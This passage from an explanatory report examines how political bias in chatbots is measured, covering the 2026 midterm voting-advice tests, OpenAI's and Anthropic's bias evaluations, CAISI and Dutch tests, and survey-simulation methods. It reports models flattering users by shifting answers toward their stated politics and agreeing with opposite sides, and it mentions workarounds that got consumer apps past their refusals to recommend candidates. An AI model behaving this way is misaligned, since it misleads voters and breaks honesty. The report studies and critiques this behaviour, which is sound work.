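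Changing a term, such as "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants", moved the answers by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, toward the side that uses the term. The change reversed which side a model supported in 17% of comparisons for the seven open models and 4% for the three commercial ones. Assumptions built into the prompt moved the answers by 1.14 points. When the prompt called the user liberal or conservative, the answers shifted toward the user's side, so a model's answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

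Argument has an even stronger effect than a label. Nogueira and colleagues, most of whom work for the Brazilian AI developer Maritaca, had a simulated user talk with 13 assistants in Portuguese for five turns about each of 38 topics. The user repeatedly demanded the assistant's opinion in some conversations, and in others argued one side without ever asking for it. The median assistant ended up agreeing with users on both sides of the same topic for 50% of topics when users asked for its opinion, and for 79% when they argued.

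These results make a model's average answer misleading. If a model gives liberal answers to liberals and conservative answers to conservatives, its average answer will be moderate, even if it never gave either group a moderate answer.

### Two tests of voting advice in the 2026 midterms

Shortly before the November 2026 US midterm elections, one test found that two leading models usually named a candidate when told to, and that each strongly favored one party. Another test found that ChatGPT almost never recommended anyone.

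Convovo, a design and research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran the first on October 21. It asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and governor, three times each, with web search on. The prompt required one name and added, "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time, according to a report by the technology news site TechCrunch described in Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026).

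Those percentages leave out refusals and votes for other candidates. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, an article on a Taiwanese news site, gives the counts from Convovo's public data. Of GPT's 1,437 answers, 1,082 (75%) named a Democrat and 313 were refusals. Grok named a Republican in 952 answers (66%) and refused 375 times. Among answers that picked a major-party candidate, each model still leaned overwhelmingly toward one party, but both models refused more than a fifth of the time even under this prompt.

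The choices also depended little on local opinion. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. In this format, each model chose more like a loyal supporter of one national party than like a typical voter in the district.

The second test is the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University. Between October 31 and November 3, they had 160 ChatGPT users in five states put political questions to their own accounts through a browser extension. In one question, the user named the cost of living as their main concern and asked whom to vote for in the Texas Senate race. ChatGPT recommended a candidate in two of its 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

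| | Convovo | Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Developer interface | Users' own ChatGPT accounts |
| Request | Name one candidate and don't hedge | Whom to vote for, given a stated priority |
| Answers that named a major-party candidate | GPT 77%, Grok 72% | 0.3% recommended someone |

Both results can be right because they describe different products and different requests. Developers use the interface, or API, to build a model into their own software, while ChatGPT adds OpenAI's instructions and safeguards to the model. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the API "doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions", and that the prompt had explicitly demanded a recommendation. Convovo's results support the point about the API, since the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same prompt.

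OpenAI's reply is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT tells people to vote for Democrats, but it doesn't show that the underlying model has no political lean. Other companies build products on the API, and their users may never learn which model they are talking to. Parikh also said that simple workarounds later got the consumer apps to recommend candidates, and that the apps' choices largely matched his earlier results.

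The source of the lean is less clear. In a follow-up on 30 races, Parikh turned off search and told the models the candidates' names. GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican, while Grok refused 27 times and picked three Democrats. He concluded that GPT's preference is in the model itself ("in the weights") and that Grok's comes from what it searches for. With search on, Grok's search results had included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers.

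The explanation for GPT is plausible because its preference persisted without any web pages. The evidence for Grok is thin. In the full version of this follow-up, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, which shows no preference either way. The test also removed search and added names and parties at the same time. Each request to Grok in the main study included about 1,240 tokens (pieces of text) that the researchers had not written and could not read, and that may have contained instructions. What Grok reads also depends on the question. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced the sources that five models used on the 2026 Senate races and found that Grok relied heavily on The New York Times.

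The Princeton researchers were mainly studying personalization. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, and each participant asked every question twice with this memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one of them from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favors Democrats) to +3 (favors Republicans) without knowing which setting had produced it. Since ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, the researchers calculated

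$$\text{memory effect}=\text{gap between settings}-\text{gap within a setting}$$

where each gap is the average difference in slant between two answers to the same question. The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Memory moved the answers toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. This is statistically significant but small, and the researchers describe the analysis as preliminary. A political lean in the judges would affect both settings, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

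A small average change can include large individual ones. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The study's only two recommendations both came with memory on. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that an audit through the API, where no user has a history, would miss some of the answers that matter most.

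### What "closest to conservatives" can mean

A model's answers vary with the format, language and user, so anyone making a reflection claim has to specify which combinations of these it covers. A narrow claim covers one combination, such as GPT-6.1 Sol's choices through the API under a prompt that forbids hedging. It can be well supported and still reveal little about ordinary use. A strong claim holds that one group is closest in every plausible combination, so a single counterexample refutes it. The Swiss referendums are a counterexample to the strong version of "chatbots are left-wing".

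Between the two is a claim about typical use. If $w_c$ is the share of conversations that take place under condition $c$, and $d_c$ is the distance between the model's answers and the group's under that condition, the average distance is

$$D=\sum_c w_c\,d_c$$

The group with the smallest $D$ then depends on the audience as well as the model. In this invented example, the model leans slightly liberal by default and adapts to its users:

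| | Distance to liberals | Distance to conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| User's politics unknown | 30 points | 32 points |
| Liberal user | 20 | 40 |
| Conservative user | 40 | 20 |
| Average if 60% are unknown, 20% liberal and 20% conservative | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| Average if 60% are unknown, 5% liberal and 35% conservative | 33.0 | 28.2 |

The same model is closest to liberals with the first audience and to conservatives with the second. A tester would need to know the real shares to settle a claim about typical use, and only the companies have the conversation records to estimate them. The Princeton audit came closer to typical use than the other tests because it used real accounts, but political scientists wrote the questions, so it can't show how often people ask for voting advice or how they word the request.

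## Claims by governments, companies and campaign groups, and the tests of them

The companies that hold these conversation records have published their own tests, but they have the most to lose from an unfavorable result. Their potential losses grew in 2025, when the US government made political neutrality a condition of selling language models to federal agencies.

### The order against "woke" AI

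On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most destructive ideologies affecting AI and "an existential threat to reliable AI".

The order gives three examples as evidence, without model names, dates or prompts. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made such images for people of other races. A third produced a response saying that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

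All three incidents may have happened. The historical pictures match a failure of Google's Gemini in February 2024, after which Google stopped it from generating images of people for several months. The example about white people's achievements has the right form for testing a claim of even-handedness, because it compares two requests that differ only in race. But three incidents can't show how common a problem is, and two of them involve images, while the order covers models that produce text.

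At first, vendors had little idea how the government would apply the order. Government Executive (2025) reported that a senior White House official called DEI the order's "main" focus but gave few details about screening. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* asked what a ban on "ideological dogmas" would mean in practice.

The Office of Management and Budget followed in December with guidance in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which defines ideological neutrality in two parts. First, models must be nonpartisan tools that do not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". The memo omits the words "such as DEI", which came after "dogmas" in the order. Second, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can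 readily see them.

This definition depends on intent and disclosure as well as on what the model writes. If a model leans left only because of its training text, its developer has not clearly broken the rule. A deliberate lean may also be acceptable if users can see it. IssueBench's finding that eight models wrote more like Democrats than Republicans supports a reflection claim but doesn't show that any vendor violated the order. The memo also sets no test questions, measure or passing score.

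Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, guides for users, a way for users to report answers that break the principles, and a "card" summarizing the model, system or data. They may ask for more, including the model's standing instructions, its content filters, and the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. An agency that asks only for the minimum may never see a bias test, because the memo doesn't require the card to contain one. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. The memo exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

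Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves. Merve Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, campaigns for stricter AI safeguards. She points out that an earlier procurement memo required independent evaluation, which this one doesn't mention. Users' complaints can go to the vendor alone, and agencies need to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although most of the large developers already had contracts.

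Her criticism is sound, but the memo doesn't bar agencies from running their own tests, and a vendor's test of its own model can be good evidence if outsiders can repeat it. OpenAI and Anthropic both published evaluations of their own models shortly before the memo came out, but only Anthropic released enough for others to rerun its test.

### OpenAI's bias score

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models in one test, and that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias in another.

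The 30% comes from about 500 questions that OpenAI prepared on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a heated liberal one to a heated conservative one. On immigration, for example, the heated liberal question refers to "racist border militarization" and the heated conservative one says that "our country is being invaded". A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looked for five faults:

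- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user hadn't asked for that
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The 30% reduction is in the average score, not the number of biased answers. GPT-4o scored 0.107, so the reduction is about 0.03 on the full scale. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to show the behavior it wanted did not score zero. The score therefore measures how closely a model follows OpenAI's standard of objectivity. It doesn't show which political group the answers resemble, because it penalizes faults in either direction.

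OpenAI reported, against its own interest, that heated liberal questions pulled the models away from objectivity more than heated conservative ones did. This could be a real political asymmetry, or it could result from differences between the two sets of questions. On immigration, the milder liberal question is about why conservatives oppose immigrants, while the milder conservative one is about the costs of an open border. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI's post contains only ten sample questions and a shortened version of the grader's instructions, and gives no margins of error.

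OpenAI got the figure of less than 0.01% by applying the same grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic. The figure is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code, and OpenAI doesn't report how many of them concerned politics. Its competitor Anthropic has published comparable figures in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for.

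If people use ChatGPT in a similar way, it could recommend the same party every time someone asked for voting advice, where bias matters most, and still show bias in only about 0.01% of conversations.

People also use chatbots differently in the week of an election than in an ordinary week. On Election Day in 2026, about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures. Convovo's test of voting advice covered only races for Congress and governor, so it missed the contests where users are most likely to ask for that help.

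OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeats the commitment to neutrality and refers back to the 2025 evaluation. It gives no scores for the newer models people were using by then.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about as even-handed as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic published the evaluation in November 2025, while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025).

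The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics and nine types of task. The prompts in each pair approached the same topic from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican health care policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would fail that pair. The share of pairs that passed was 97% for Gemini, 96% for Grok, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

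A score of 94% means that about 81 pairs failed, but the score would be the same whether Republicans got the worse answer in all of those pairs or in half of them. Anthropic released the prompts and the grader's instructions, so an outsider could rerun the test and count the failures on each side.

With 1,350 independent pairs, chance alone would move a score near 95% by about a point either way. The margin is probably wider here because many pairs share a topic. Even so, Gemini's three-point lead over Sonnet 4.5 may be more than noise, although Anthropic called the four leading models similar.

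Claude was grading itself and its competitors, so Anthropic compared Claude's judgments with GPT-5's. The two models agreed on 92% of the pairs they both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. These figures overstate how consistent the graders were, because two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If the human graders passed a similar share, their agreement was barely above chance, and the quality being measured may be hard for anyone to judge consistently.

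The graders differed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. Claude marked such pairs as failures. Claude's rule is better, because a model that argues for one party and avoids arguing for the other isn't treating them alike. But Llama's low score is partly a result of using that rule.

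Claude also ran with its usual standing instructions, which included being even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with none. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference, and Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that many models take a more neutral stance when prompted to. The comparison with GPT-5 is therefore between Claude's consumer setup and the model that developers receive without instructions.

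Anthropic has since reported higher scores with less detail. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and linked to the published method. In October, the company announced 99% for three newer models. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) checked five Anthropic pages and found no mention of the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that run. The improvement could come from the models, the prompts or the grader.

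The Stochastic Parrot, an AI-run website, then carried out its own test with 36 mirror-image pairs. Two graders from other companies passed Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 36 and 35 pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 34 and 35. The test can't confirm a score of 99%, because with so few pairs the plausible range runs from 82% to 100%. Repeating a single pair was more informative. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version of an email involving a neighbor in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. One email doesn't establish a general pattern, but OpenAI or anyone else can check the result.

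### The Washington Post's test and the claims for Grok

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six models political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. (The newspaper's owner, Jeff Bezos, founded Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.) The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results. Models from four developers were in both this test and Anthropic's, but the versions differed.

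| Developer | Pairs treated evenly (Anthropic, 2025) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (Post, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 7% |
| xAI | 96% | 40% |
| Anthropic | 95% | 43% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 80% |

The Anthropic figures are for Claude Opus. The order is the same in both columns, but xAI is one point behind Google in Anthropic's test and 33 points behind in the Post's. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. Anthropic mostly asked models to help each side and compared the help they gave, while the Post asked them questions and looked at which side's arguments appeared in the answers.

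A chatbot that gives left-wing answers but writes equally good essays for both parties would do very well on Anthropic's essay tasks and very badly on the Post's test. One that answers every question with arguments from both sides but refuses to write Republican essays would get the opposite results. Both would lose points on OpenAI's score, the first for stating opinions and the second for refusing.

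Anthropic's own data contain a similar reversal. Anthropic also measured how often models acknowledged opposing views, and Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 46%. Gemini, which led on even-handedness, was not among the top four, so it must have scored no more than about 31%. Yet in the Post's test a later Gemini presented both sides 93% of the time. Unlike most users who ask a question, a user who requests a persuasive essay has asked for one side. Each company could truthfully advertise first place by choosing a measure on which it leads.

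Anthropic's count of opposing views was also wrong at first. The company reported 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and corrected this to 35% eleven days later, which moved the model from below Grok and Llama to just above them. Publishing the correction was good practice, and the change in ranking shows that the models' scores were close.

The Post's test has weaknesses too. Its percentages suggest that it used about 30 questions, in which case Claude and Grok differ by a single answer. The test also rewards models for presenting both sides, whether or not the question warrants it. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory, which the test counted as a success. The Decoder objects that on some of the test's topics, right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. A fair test would separate questions of fact from questions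 of value before scoring them. The Post published its code, so others can check how much these choices affect the results.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops Grok, has promoted it as a "truth-seeking" alternative to "woke" chatbots. In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but more of its answers leaned left than right. On transgender rights, its answers gave only the right-leaning position, which matches Musk's. The Decoder suspects that someone at xAI deliberately changed the model's answers on that topic.

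One topic is weak evidence for that, but the Swedish study of writing assistance also found that Grok 4.3 differed from five other models in the same direction on gender recognition law. Two tests in different countries make it likely that Grok 4.3 differs on this issue. They can't establish why, which matters under the budget office's definition. Grok 4's score of 96% supports the claim that it gave both sides similar help, but not the claim that Grok's own answers are balanced. Convovo found that a later version overwhelmingly chose Republicans, which counts against the second claim.

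The mismatch is clearer for Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social media platform Gab. Gab says it built Arya "with Christian values and conservative principles", but half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and right-leaning answers were rare.

An independent test can be weaker evidence than a test by a company that sells a chatbot. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, from Brookings, a think tank that sells no chatbot, gave seven chatbots political quizzes and concluded that only Grok had changed much in response to the new politics in Washington. The quizzes were designed to place individual people on a partisan scale, and they have all the problems of forced answers. Anthropic sells a chatbot, but its 2025 evaluation is better evidence about how models treat users' requests, because the tasks resemble real ones and anyone can rerun them.

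### Tests by public bodies

The US government has also tested whether Chinese models repeat Chinese Communist Party positions. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards institute NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models did.

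CAISI has an interest in the outcome of its tests. The administration's AI plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the announcement quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying "American AI dominates". The ratio also doesn't show the underlying rates. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading party talking points in a minority of its answers, 5% in English and 12% in Chinese.

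CAISI used a larger set of questions for a model from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, and explained its measure more clearly. The evaluators had a list of party talking points for each question, and the score is the average percentage of those points that the model's answer aligns with. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English. These scores can't be compared with those in the DeepSeek report because the questions had changed.

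Asking in Chinese instead of English raised Kimi's score almost fourfold, about the same as the ratio between Chinese and American models in CAISI's earlier headline. A claim that "Chinese AI repeats propaganda" therefore needs to name the language of the questions. CAISI also labels the score "censorship", but it measures agreement with talking points, which captures repetition of the official line more than refusal to discuss a topic. Because the reference data are a party's positions, the score does not measure whether the model reflects the opinions of Chinese people.

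Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, tested national bias by describing imaginary violations of international law and then swapping the aggressor and the victim. This way, they did not have to decide in advance which country's narrative was wrong. In a model's answers, the same action might be a "security operation" by one country and an "invasion" by the other. They tested seven open models from the United States, Europe and China, and used Claude Opus 4.5 to score the difference between each pair of answers from 0 to 15.

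The researchers also ran controls, which the company evaluations lack. Any two long answers differ somewhat, so they repeated the test with invented countries and with pairs such as France and Germany that have no recent conflict. All seven models were more uneven for countries in conflict or political tension than in the controls, by 0.50 points for Google's Gemma and 2.11 for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. That Qwen model scored 4.96 in the main test, but more than half of this also appeared in the controls, so the full score cannot be attributed to politics.

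The country a model came from predicted its score poorly. OpenAI's two open models scored 2.87 and 4.53, and the smaller model's score was close to those of the most uneven Chinese models. A second grader from another company produced consistent rankings, and hiding the country names from the graders had a minor effect. Abboud and colleagues argue that the company evaluations often overlook subtle differences in language and reasoning. Their study supports this for international conflicts, though it did not test the companies' main commercial products.

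In October 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers and found that they favoured one party on the left and one on the right. It gave the chatbots profiles of voters who agreed with particular parties, so it knew which party they should recommend for each profile. In 56% of cases, they put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA first. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%. The chatbots almost never recommended the Christian Democrats, even to voters whose profiles matched that party.

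If a dozen parties had equal numbers of matching profiles, any two of them should together come first only about 17% of the time. The chatbots seem to have sent left-leaning voters to the best-known party on the left and right-leaning voters to the best-known party on the right. A left–right score could miss this entirely, because the errors would cancel. The pattern resembles the way simulated voters follow party labels too closely, and in a country with many parties it could take votes from the smaller ones.

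### Campaigners and their evidence

Hickok's organization and other civil society groups have invoked the executive order against a company the administration favors. They told the budget office that federal use of Grok violates the order because Grok is "neither objective nor neutral". Their examples include its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent doubts about the number of people killed in the Holocaust. According to Hickok, the administration took no action and kept expanding its use of Grok.

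The coalition's evidence, like the order's, consists of striking incidents, with no measure of how often they occur and no comparison between models. An official who accepts the order's three examples as proof of bias therefore has no good reason to dismiss the coalition's. The coalition's incidents bear directly on the order's requirement of truthfulness, since a false statement about the Holocaust is false whatever other models write. They are weaker evidence about how Grok usually behaves or whether it favors one side of ordinary political debates.

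Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had even less evidence in July 2025 when he demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta for how chatbots had ranked the last five presidents on antisemitism. By his own account, three of six chatbots put Trump last and one refused to answer. The question is public, so anyone can repeat the test. But one question can't establish a political lean, and no survey or official record gives a correct order to check the answers against. The question also required a ranking, so a chatbot could be faulted either for giving an opinion or for declining to.

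The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, ran a much larger test in March 2025. It asked four models how strongly they agreed with statements about Jews and Israel, and collected 8,600 answers from each. The group reported bias in all four, with the worst results for Meta's Llama. With that many answers, random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation for the results, though the number of answers has no bearing on how representative the statements are.

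Meta objected that people usually ask open-ended questions and don't make a chatbot pick from a list. Google objected that the group had tested a version of Gemini for developers, not the consumer app. Like OpenAI's reply to Convovo, these objections are reasons to doubt a claim about everyday use, but they don't explain the measured answers. The companies could have asked their consumer products open-ended questions on the same subjects and published the replies.

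## How to design a test that can settle such a claim

Companies that dislike a test result usually object to how the tester asked the questions. The objection is often reasonable, because the tester's choices can determine the result. These choices can also make a poor simulation look good.

### How much the analyst's choices matter

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 people who had completed two psychological questionnaires. One measured the belief that people generally get what they deserve, and the other measured gut feelings toward Black and white Americans. The study simulated the group in 252 ways, nearly any of which a researcher could have defended. They combined nine models with several settings for randomness or reasoning effort, three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions.

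Among the real people, scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, so one researcher could have reported a strong positive link and another a clear negative one. Changing a single setting was sometimes enough to change the conclusion. When GPT-3.5's temperature, which controls randomness, was set to 1, the correlation was 0.24, close to the human value. It was 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

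A configuration that did well on one measure often did poorly on another. How closely a configuration matched the spread of answers on one questionnaire did not significantly predict how closely it matched the spread on the other. The configurations that best ranked people by their belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at estimating the link between the questionnaires.

A sample of 85 people is a noisy benchmark. When Cummins split the sample into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, about as much as a typical simulation differed from one half. But noise in the human data can't explain why the configurations differed so much from one another, since they all simulated the same people. The range of their results was just as wide with the randomness set to zero.

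In a second study, Cummins repeated part of Argyle and colleagues' work on the first silicon samples, which had reported that GPT-3 reproduced the pattern of associations among survey items such as party, ideology and church attendance. Cummins tried 66 configurations on 500 of the respondents and scored each by the correlation between the real and simulated patterns. Argyle and colleagues' original simulation scored 0.72. Of the new configurations, 13 produced too little usable output to score, and the rest ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. The best used GPT-3.5 with high randomness and a full description of each person. Much the same settings had done worse than about three-quarters of the configurations in the first study, so a published success is a poor guide to which settings will work on another problem. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, but the newer ones did no better than the older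 ones.

### A protocol

Testers can guard against this by making their choices before they see the answers. The earlier example of a simulation claim was that a named model, told to answer as conservative registered voters, comes within four points of a probability survey, on average, across 40 questions. A test of this claim could have eight steps.

1. State the claim and the error that would refute it. Here, the claim passes if the whole confidence interval for the average error is below four points and fails if the whole interval is above. Otherwise it remains open. The limit also has to be well above the sampling floor, or even a perfect model could fail. This step stops people from switching yardsticks later. Aaru's figure for heirs who keep their parents' wealth manager, for example, looked like a success or a failure depending on the yardstick.

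2. Fix the prompts, settings and model version. This prevents a tester from trying dozens of configurations and reporting the luckiest. Testers who need to compare configurations can choose one on half of the human data and score it on the other half. When Cummins did this with the 85 people, the winner's error was below 0.01 on the first half and 0.38 on the second. With the 500 survey respondents, the winner's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80, so the half used for choosing must be large. Rothschild and colleagues also suggest running a fixed set of material through the model periodically, which can reveal an unannounced update.

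3. Use questions newer than the model, so that it can't answer from memory. The tester should store the model's answers before the survey results come out, and either turn off web search or record what the model read.

4. Sample many wordings and option orders. Suppose that a model's figure varies from one reasonable wording to another with a standard deviation of six points. A result from one wording then has a margin of about 12 points, even if the tester runs it a thousand times, while the average of 16 wordings has a margin of about 3. The description of the group needs the same treatment. Rothschild and colleagues warn that signaling identity by a name instead of a label, or writing in the third person instead of the first, can change the results, especially for small groups. A vendor that sells a product with one fixed prompt can ask for a test of that prompt alone, but the result then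 applies only to that product.

5. Recruit enough members of the group. Without them, the test will end without an answer, whatever the model's quality.

6. Compare the model with simple baselines, such as last year's survey or the average for all voters. This prevents a vendor from taking credit for accuracy that anyone could get for free. Besides their lookup table, Chen and colleagues fitted ordinary statistical models, such as logistic regression, to real answers. On American attitudes, even the best language models did worse than these.

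7. Report subgroups and the gaps between them. An accurate total can hide errors that would mislead a user. Chen and colleagues imagined a team using simulated people to decide which segment of the public to target. The models made the gaps between segments two to four times too large and pointed to the wrong segment in 50% to 72% of cases. On questions about values in different countries, they invented divisions that real people don't have in up to 41% of cases.

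8. Publish the prompts and every output, including refusals. Dropping refusals can flatter a model. Among the configurations that Cummins could score in the second study, the number of respondents with complete simulated answers ranged from 6 to 500. Published outputs also let a critic rescore the test with another measure. They make the questions unsuitable for testing later models, so each new test needs new questions.

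A firm's system can be tested without the firm revealing how it works. An independent tester could send the firm the 40 questions, receive the system's predicted percentages before the survey ends, and publish them with the survey results. The result would apply only to the version tested.

### A group that is 2% of adults

The fifth step is the most expensive. Suppose a company says that its model gives the views of a religious minority that makes up 2% of adults. To estimate the share of the group that holds some view to within 5 points, on an evenly split question, a pollster needs

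$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.5\times 0.5}{0.05^2}\approx 384$$

members of the group. In a random sample of all adults, only one person in 50 belongs to it, so finding 384 members would take about 19,200 interviews.

Even that isn't enough to show that the model is within 5 points of the truth, because the human estimate also has sampling error. The last column of the table shows how often a model with no error would pass such a test, if the test has the usual 5% risk of approving a model that is 5 points off.

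| Members interviewed | Random interviews needed | Margin of error | Chance that a perfect model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 22 points | 0% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 10 points | 0% |
| 384 | 19,200 | 5 points | 25% |
| 860 | 43,000 | 3.3 points | 80% |

An ordinary national poll of 1,000 adults thus can't confirm any useful claim about this group, and it can refute only a very inaccurate one. Morris and colleagues report that errors in Verasight's first test reached 30 points for small subgroups, but much of an error that large could be chance if the subgroup had only 20 people. A company that says it checked its model against a national survey has probably not tested its claims about small groups.

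A pollster can reach the group more cheaply than by conducting 43,000 random interviews. One way is to oversample, which means interviewing more people from places or lists where members are common and then weighting the results. This works well if the group is concentrated somewhere, but it can miss members who live elsewhere. Another way is to combine surveys. A weekly poll of 1,500 adults would reach about 30 members a week and 384 in 13 weeks, provided that the wording stayed the same and opinion didn't change much. Asking each person many questions also makes the estimate of the average error more precise, but by less than if each person's answers were unrelated.

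Volunteer panels can appear to contain many members of a small group when a large share of them are careless or dishonest respondents. If a group makes up 2% of a panel and 1% of the other respondents tick its box by mistake or to qualify for a reward, about a third of its apparent members will be false. If 80% of real members hold a view and the false members split evenly, the survey result will be 70%, and a perfect model will seem to be 10 points off. *Reflections from AAPOR 2026* (2026), by the Swedish polling firm Novus, describes how YouGov had to fully retract a finding about Generation Z churchgoers. At the same conference, the pollster Gary Langer explained how both human fraud and bots can compromise such panels.

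### Correcting a large simulated sample with a small human one

If a company has interviewed some members of a group, it can use their answers to correct the simulation as well as to test it. The method, called rectification, starts with the average of the model's predictions for a large number of people, $N$. It then adds the average difference between the real and predicted answers of a small human sample, $n$:

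$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-\hat y_j)$$

Here $\hat y$ is the model's prediction for a person and $y$ is the person's real answer. Suppose the model predicts 70% support among 10,000 members of a group. A pollster interviews 100 members, for whom the model predicts 68% support, but the real figure is 55%. The model was 13 points too high, so we subtract 13 points from 70% to get a corrected estimate of 57%.

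If the 100 people are a random sample of the group, this removes the model's average error, whatever caused it. It doesn't guarantee a more precise answer than the 100 interviews alone. When the model's predictions for individuals are poor, the differences vary a lot and add noise. Statisticians therefore multiply every prediction in the formula by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the formula is unchanged, and at 0 it ignores the model and gives the human average. With the best $\lambda$ and a very large simulated sample, the result is as precise as a human sample of

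$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

people, where $\rho$ is the correlation between real and predicted answers across individuals. At a correlation of 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, 100 interviews become the equivalent of 104. At 0.7 they would become 196.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues tested this in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2026), using one question each on diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. They simulated answers with two methods based on prompts and two based on further training with survey data, then corrected the results with 100 human answers. The table gives the range across the four methods, averaged over the questions. Bias is the error as a percentage of the true average.

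| Estimate | Bias | Gain in effective sample size over the 100 people alone |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 35% to 86% | Not valid |
| Corrected with $\lambda=1$ | 7% to 19% | −43% to −32% |
| Corrected with the best $\lambda$ | 3% to 5% | 1% to 7% |

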